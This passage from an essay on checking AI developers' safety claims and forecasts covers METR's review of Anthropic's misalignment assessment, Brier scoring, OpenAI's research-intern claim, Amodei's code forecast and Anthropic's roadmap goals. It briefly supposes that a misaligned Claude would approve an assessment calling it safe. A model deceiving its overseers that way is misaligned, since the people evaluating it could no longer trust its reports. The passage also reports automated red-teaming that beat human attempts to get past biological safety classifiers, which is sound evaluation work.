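They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The central test applies here to a whole research programme. If Anthropic's methods would give the same result for a safe model and for one that hides dangerous aims, then "we looked and found little" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however long the report is.

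In an unusual example, Anthropic included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment in the August report. A misaligned Claude would have good reason to approve an assessment that called it safe, so its approval could count for very little. Specific criticism would be worth more, because a person can check whether Claude has found a real gap without trusting Claude.

METR's reason for agreeing can also go out of date quickly. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough, it could rise with each new model even if the safeguards stayed the same. The August section dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2. By the time the review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic had finished training Model 3, and a variant of it went on sale 20 days later. A reader who saw "METR agrees that the risk is low" in late October might well have assumed that it applied to the models Anthropic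 was using that week.

#### How much a reviewer's agreement is worth

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. But a developer with a veto could publish every favourable review and block some of the damning ones, which would make the favourable ones look more representative than they are. A critical review published under those terms is better evidence than a favourable one that the reviewer was free to criticise.

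Money and access could also influence what a reviewer writes. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's own policy rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. METR can reasonably claim to meet that standard, since its donors could fund other work, but its reports would lose most of what makes them distinctive if the companies stopped giving it access.

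METR had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, but it still wrote that one report didn't support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that one section understated the acceleration. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have written these things. The low overall risk ratings deserve a little more caution, because they are what Anthropic wanted.

### When alarming text is just as empty

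Everything so far also applies to warnings. Suppose a commentator writes, "This technology could destroy us, and nobody is in control." If people who worry about AI would write this 90% of the time when Heron has crossed the threshold and 85% of the time when it hasn't, the reader's estimate of the chance that Heron has crossed it should rise only from 30% to 31%.

Mother Jones collected some of the most alarmed reactions to METR's November findings. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The six-month deadline is better than most, but "reasonable chance" might mean 3% or 30%, and if nothing happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to say whether he was right. Mother Jones calls such an early date an outlier, even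 among people who take these risks seriously.

Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The claim is startling, but it does rather well on the tests. Readers can see from "naively" that the result comes from extending a trend, and her essay gives the assumptions, so someone who expects the trend to slow can change them. She also agreed that the debate most urgently needs much more and better concrete evidence, which people don't usually say when they are trying to frighten readers into agreement.

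Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that an intelligence explosion now seems likely in 2027 "after all" is short on detail, but his record makes it more informative. Earlier in 2026 he had delayed his forecast date for automated coding by several years, and he moved it earlier again when he saw new evidence. Readers know he would have written something calmer if the evidence had been less alarming. They have no such reason to think that a pundit who has predicted doom every month since 2023, or a company that has called every one of its models safe, would say something different if the facts were different. METR's finding is similarly more persuasive because its own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

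Alarmed commentary can also rest on a single source. Cotra based her conclusion on METR's public report, and the same report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, shortened its forecasts. If a report of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 2, it takes a reader from 30% to 46%. A reader who then counts three alarmed essays about it as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 2, ends at 87%. If the essays only repeat the report, the reader should stay at 46%. An essay deserves extra weight if its author has seen other evidence, such as Anthropic's private data, or has found a flaw or a strength in METR's reasoning that other readers missed.

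Tone is a poor guide to how informative a summary is. Rodriguez opens *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by calling METR's findings possibly the scariest AI report she has ever read. But she then gives the estimate with its range of 1.3 to 3, limits it to tasks that people can easily measure, and explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% that METR attributes to AI. Her article gives a fuller account than investors got from the sober phrase "may imminently meet".

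## How to check a forecast or plan after its date

When the date in a forecast passes, anyone can compare the developer's words with what happened. The comparison is only fair if somebody prepared for it, because web pages change and people easily reinterpret a vague sentence once they know the result. The work has five steps:

1. Save the exact words on the day they appear, preferably in a public archive, so that nobody can accuse you of editing them.
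2. Before anyone knows the result, write down what will count as a success, a failure or an unclear case.
3. Choose the evidence, and prefer evidence that the developer doesn't control.
4. When the date arrives, score the forecast that the developer made, even if it has since published a new one.
5. Record every change of wording, with its date and any reason the developer gave.

Saving copies is useful because even careful developers make mistakes with dates. For a time, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gave 15 September 2026 as the deadline for a security project that was due on 30 September. Anthropic corrected the date on 29 July and noted the change in its log. Without that note, a reader could have mistaken the correction for an unannounced extension.

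Independent evidence is usually the hardest part of a check to obtain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks AI can handle by how long they would take a person. This is useful for checking claims about coding agents, but METR warns that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The results therefore couldn't settle whether Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" has arrived. Legg's own test requires full access to a system's workings, which only the developer can grant.

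### The Brier score

The standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a forecast with probability *p*, the penalty is:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it arrives before 2028, his score is (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. If it doesn't, his score is 0.65² = 0.4225.

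Suppose Legg really believes 65%. The last column shows the average penalty he should expect for each number he might publish:

| Published forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average he should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The main attraction of the Brier score is that forecasters do best by publishing the probabilities they actually believe. A count of right and wrong answers would treat forecasts of 65% and 90% alike.

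Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in "two to three years" without giving a probability, so there is no *p* to put in the formula. If 2029 ends without AGI, the penalty should be 0.81 for a 90% forecast and 0.36 for a 60% forecast. A reader could record that his range was wrong, but couldn't choose between these penalties without knowing how confident he was.

Hassabis's forecasts also show why a scorer should record every version. Marcus and Tom's Guide collected ranges he gave in 2026 that together cover every year from 2028 to 2036. If AGI arrives in any of those years, his supporters can cite an interview in which he predicted it.

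A scorer should enter Legg's earlier 50% "by 2028" and later 65% "before 2028" as two forecasts, since the deadlines may differ by a year. The 50% may date from 2009, when he first gave even odds for 2028, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. That profile is AI-generated, so the 2009 text is worth finding to see whether Legg was already talking about "minimal" AGI. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, which seems to give too little credit for foresight. It is fairer to compare the forecast with other people's from the same year. Someone who said 5% in 2009 would get a much worse score, 0.9025, if the event happens.

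#### How little one forecast proves

We will learn little about Legg's skill from whether his forecast comes true. Suppose you think he is equally likely to be well calibrated or overconfident, and that if he is overconfident, only 40% of the events he puts at 65% come true. The chance that he is well calibrated then rises from 50% to 62% if minimal AGI arrives in time, and falls to 37% if it doesn't.

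Even ten forecasts aren't many. A developer that gives ten events a 70% chance each, when their real chance is 50%, will see seven or more happen about 17% of the time. With 50 forecasts, the chance of seeing at least 70% of them come true is below 1%. These calculations assume that the events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts usually aren't. One large jump in capability could make a dozen forecasts come true together.

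Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful either. If 30 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.21. Another forecaster gives 30 of the events a 90% chance and the other 70 a 4% chance, and the events happen at about those rates. This forecaster is about as well calibrated but has an average penalty below 0.06, and people can use the forecasts to decide which events to prepare for.

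### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its target of building an automated research intern. OpenAI had given no probability to score, so judging the claim means comparing the system with what OpenAI had said it would build.

| When | Description of the intern | Help from people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Jakub Pachocki | A system that significantly speeds up human research | Not stated |
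| March 2026, a secondhand account | Runs experiments, analyses data and makes small discoveries | Works autonomously |
| Before the deadline, another secondhand account | Handles specific research problems that would take a person several days | "Autonomous" |
| September 2026, OpenAI | Carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works "under human direction" |

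The third description, from Greverse, counts in OpenAI's favour because it suggests that the company was already talking about tasks of several days and didn't choose that length after seeing the results. Autonomy is less clear. Greverse called the intern autonomous, and AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, described a system that runs experiments autonomously. A system can work alone between instructions and still be under human direction, but someone who had read either account might not accept the September version.

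The evidence is also weaker than the announcement suggests. The longest tasks in OpenAI's headline figures take four to eight hours, while "a few days" of work is more like 16 to 32 hours. OpenAI reports that over half of the agents' successes on the four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Its definition allows interventions, but their size matters because a one-line correction counts the same as rescuing a failing attempt.

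An AI classifier decided whether the agents had succeeded, and The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Without the uncertain tasks, the success rate is 40/70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

In November OpenAI published a more direct comparison with a human assistant. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. A mid-career engineer is a higher standard than an intern. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but it is better evidence that the model qualifies as an "intern" than how long agents run. Some researchers complained that the agents lack research taste and produce "slop" that needs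 close review.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment. It proposes checking whether better models arrive faster than before. That would be a good check on the pace of research, but it wouldn't settle whether the automated intern works, because OpenAI could speed up by buying more chips, or have a capable intern and still be held up waiting for experiments to finish.

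Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check the claim itself by drawing a random sample of the multi-day tasks researchers had delegated, then asking people outside the project to grade the results and count the interventions. OpenAI hasn't published such a review. A fair ledger entry would be "met under the developer's September definition, according to the developer".

OpenAI still has time to do better with the automated researcher due in March 2028. For example, it could announce now that an outside evaluator will choose 50 of its planned month-long projects at random, and that the target is met if the system completes at least 25 without help after the initial instructions. People could then argue about the threshold of 25 before anyone knew the result.

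### Amodei's forecast about code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the first forecast was 10 September 2025. The second can't be proved wrong, because he said only that it might happen.

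The difficulty is the phrase "the code". The answer depends on the denominator, meaning the total from which someone calculates the 90%:

| Denominator | Later figure | Was it 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All production code | 27–41% in spring 2026 | No |
| Code contributions at Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Unclear, since the figure is from a year later |
| Everything anyone generates, including drafts and throwaway scripts | No reliable figure | Unknown |

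The first figure comes from AI Prophecy Index, a website that scores public forecasts about AI, and the second from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus.

The third denominator can change whether the forecast counts as correct, even within one company. In a hypothetical week, engineers write 1,000 lines of product code by hand. AI writes 3,000 lines of product code and another 8,000 lines of test scripts and rejected drafts. AI has then written 75% of the new product code but 92% of all the new code, so Amodei's forecast would be wrong by the first measure and right by the second.

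AI's share can also be high while people are still programming. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links Amodei's forecast to a report that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Suppose people made 1,000 of each day's changes in both months. AI's share would have risen from 60% to 97% even though people were writing as much as before.

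Amodei didn't limit his forecast to Anthropic, so on the plain reading it was wrong. The record should also mention that Anthropic passed 90% by September 2026 at the latest, because his forecast was much closer for his own company than for others. Insiders often see how quickly a tool spreads among the people who build it and underestimate how long other firms will take. Amodei could have specified in two or three words which companies the 90% covered.

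### The Frontier Safety Roadmap's goals

Plans are easier to check than forecasts because the developer can control most of what they require. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had recorded an outcome for six of its goals:

| Goal | Outcome | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Met by April | It had chosen two projects and begun work |
| Write a report on data retention | Met in March, with no follow-up goal | An internal report that outsiders can't read |
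| Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects, due 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | A description of its prototypes |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July | A public policy framework |
| Build world-class internal red-teaming, due 1 January 2027 | Met early, in October | Results of a comparison with outsiders |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, due 1 October | Retired on 19 October | An account of what it had and hadn't done |

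Anthropic's red-teaming goal, to find ways around its own safeguards, has the best evidence. Anthropic had paid outsiders to try to break the classifiers that block dangerous biological answers. It then ran an automated system on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and matched it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months.

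These results are specific and would have embarrassed Anthropic if they had gone the other way. But Anthropic ran both sides and judged the winner, and 24 comparisons based on eight questions provide weaker evidence than 24 independent ones. The comparisons also cover only biological weapons. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, and could let one of the outsiders who lost check a few of the winning attacks.

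The moonshot projects are harder to judge. One aimed to learn how work would go under extreme security, and Anthropic built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. It put less effort into matching physical security, in favour of other work. The other project produced a working check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic renamed this project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now thinks the original term suggested too narrow an approach. The change may be good engineering, but a reader needs the old wording to judge how much of the original goal Anthropic achieved.

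None of the log's entries records a missed goal. An outside scorer would record at least one, because the first phase of the moonshot projects wasn't finished on 15 May, and a postponement is still a miss against the original date. Anthropic did handle it better than if it had missed the deadline in silence. It announced the postponement ten days beforehand and explained that it preferred to spend the resources on its company-wide security upgrade.

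The alignment goal is a more serious case, because Anthropic retired it 18 days after it was due. The company kept the constitution public and tested models against it, but it admits that it challenged its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught. These decisions may be sensible, but once a deadline has passed, the developer should say whether it met the goal before removing it, and "partly met" would be fair here.

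Two other changes affect future scoring. In July Anthropic changed the start of its 90-day period for publishing a new constitution from an internal update to the deployment of a model trained on it, which can give the company more time. In October it added data-centre and platform security to the upgrade due in July 2027, where the target is "a strong majority" of a list. If a list has 20 items and the company has finished 14, it is at 70%. Adding ten unfinished items lowers that to 47%, but if those items are easy, the company could soon finish them and reach 80%. Without seeing the list, an outsider can't tell whether the additions made the target harder or easier to meet.

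The next goal, a policy proposal on embedded evaluators, is due on 15 December 2026. Anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic has published it.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and that start is much harder to check. According to the Associated Press, Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. He called six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

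Outsiders never saw the November date, and Anthropic described the delay first as a risk to investors and only later as a safety measure. The blog Tech Trenches adds that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

The point about products is weaker than it sounds, because those models had finished pretraining before the delay and would have gone on sale anyway. If the delay is real, customers should notice it in 2027 as a gap before the next generation of models, but they won't know how long the gap would have been without the delay.

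But the blogger is right that Anthropic controls the dates, and they are imprecise even in its own account. A move from "November to January" that lasts at least six weeks could last anywhere from six to 13 weeks, so an outsider can't score it.

Evaluators embedded in the company could, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some. They could confirm several things:

- Planning documents from before 26 October would show whether November was a firm date or a hopeful one.
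- Records of chip deliveries would show whether the run could have started in November anyway.
- Job logs would show when pretraining began and what the chips did in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, most of the freed computing power went to other models.
- Staff records would support or contradict the claim, which Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

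The same people could check Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but plenty of work could count as either kind. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, improves both its safety and its usefulness. Tech Trenches complains that nobody has promised to check the wait or to publish a log of the jobs that used the model. An evaluator could sample those jobs and report how many were hard to classify, without revealing their purpose.

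Evaluators would find a company's motives harder to judge. A company can delay a training run both for safety and because its data weren't ready, and its managers may not know which reason mattered more. The public only needs to learn whether the run could have started on time and whether the security and alignment work got done.

### Ledgers of AI forecasts

Few readers will keep their own records, but they can rely on a good ledger for much of the work. AI Forecast Ledger numbers each forecast, attaches archived copies and quotations to news items, and notes which forecasts each item bears on. It keeps this news separate from its graded verdicts. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can still go back to the quotations and archived copies and judge for themselves.

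The ledger's short labels can omit important details. Its label for Amodei's forecast ends "by 2025", which leaves out his September deadline and the question of whose code he meant.

AI Prophecy Index shows some deeper problems. In spring 2026 it covered 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, none of whom runs an AI developer. The index uses AI to help write its assessments, and rightly advises readers to check the linked source before relying on them. One prediction said that large technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The index marked it as confirmed by adding up the companies' cloud revenue, although it acknowledged that they don't report AI revenue separately. Much of that revenue has nothing to do with AI, so this is another example of the denominator problem.

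The index also calculates a hit rate from resolved predictions only, which overstates forecasters' accuracy in the early years. A prediction about 2027 can come true in 2026 (the index judged that one about $1 trillion of annual AI investment had), but it usually can't fail until 2027 is over. Suppose five of someone's ten predictions for the end of 2027 will come true, three of them by mid-2026. The hit rate in mid-2026 will be three out of three, but the final rate will be five out of ten. A ledger can avoid this by counting each prediction only after its deadline.

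A hit rate also ignores probabilities. The index lists Cotra's forecast, at about 80% confidence, that AI would solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting hits treats this forecast the same as a claim of certainty, but it should receive a squared-error penalty of 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

### What scoring rewards

If people take scores seriously, developers will try to improve them, and the easiest way is to choose easy questions. Suppose a developer has made four hard forecasts with an average penalty of 0.3. It then adds 16 forecasts of almost certain events, such as releasing another model next year, and gives each a 99% chance. If they all come true, its average penalty falls to 0.06, although it forecasts no better than before. Comparing developers only on questions that all of them have answered removes this advantage.

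Companies may do the same with plans. A goal to start a project is easier to meet than a goal to finish one, so a company that expects journalists to count its missed deadlines will set more goals for starting projects. A scorer should therefore note how hard each goal was, and give some credit when a company narrowly missed a demanding goal and explained why.

The worst effect of checking forecasts would be to discourage disclosure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tests forecasts against data from OpenAI and Google but uses little from Anthropic, which hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. The evidence against the optimistic forecasts therefore came from the two companies that disclosed the most relevant data, while Anthropic's agents were largely left out of the comparison.

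Careless use of the Brier score can favor developers that publish no forecasts. The score counts penalties, so such a developer has a total of 0, the same as a perfect forecaster. One remedy is to assign each such developer a default forecast, such as the median of independent forecasters on the same question, and publish the resulting score beside the others. The developer could then improve its score only by publishing its own forecast. A ledger of plans could likewise include a row for every frontier developer, even those with no dated safety goals to check.
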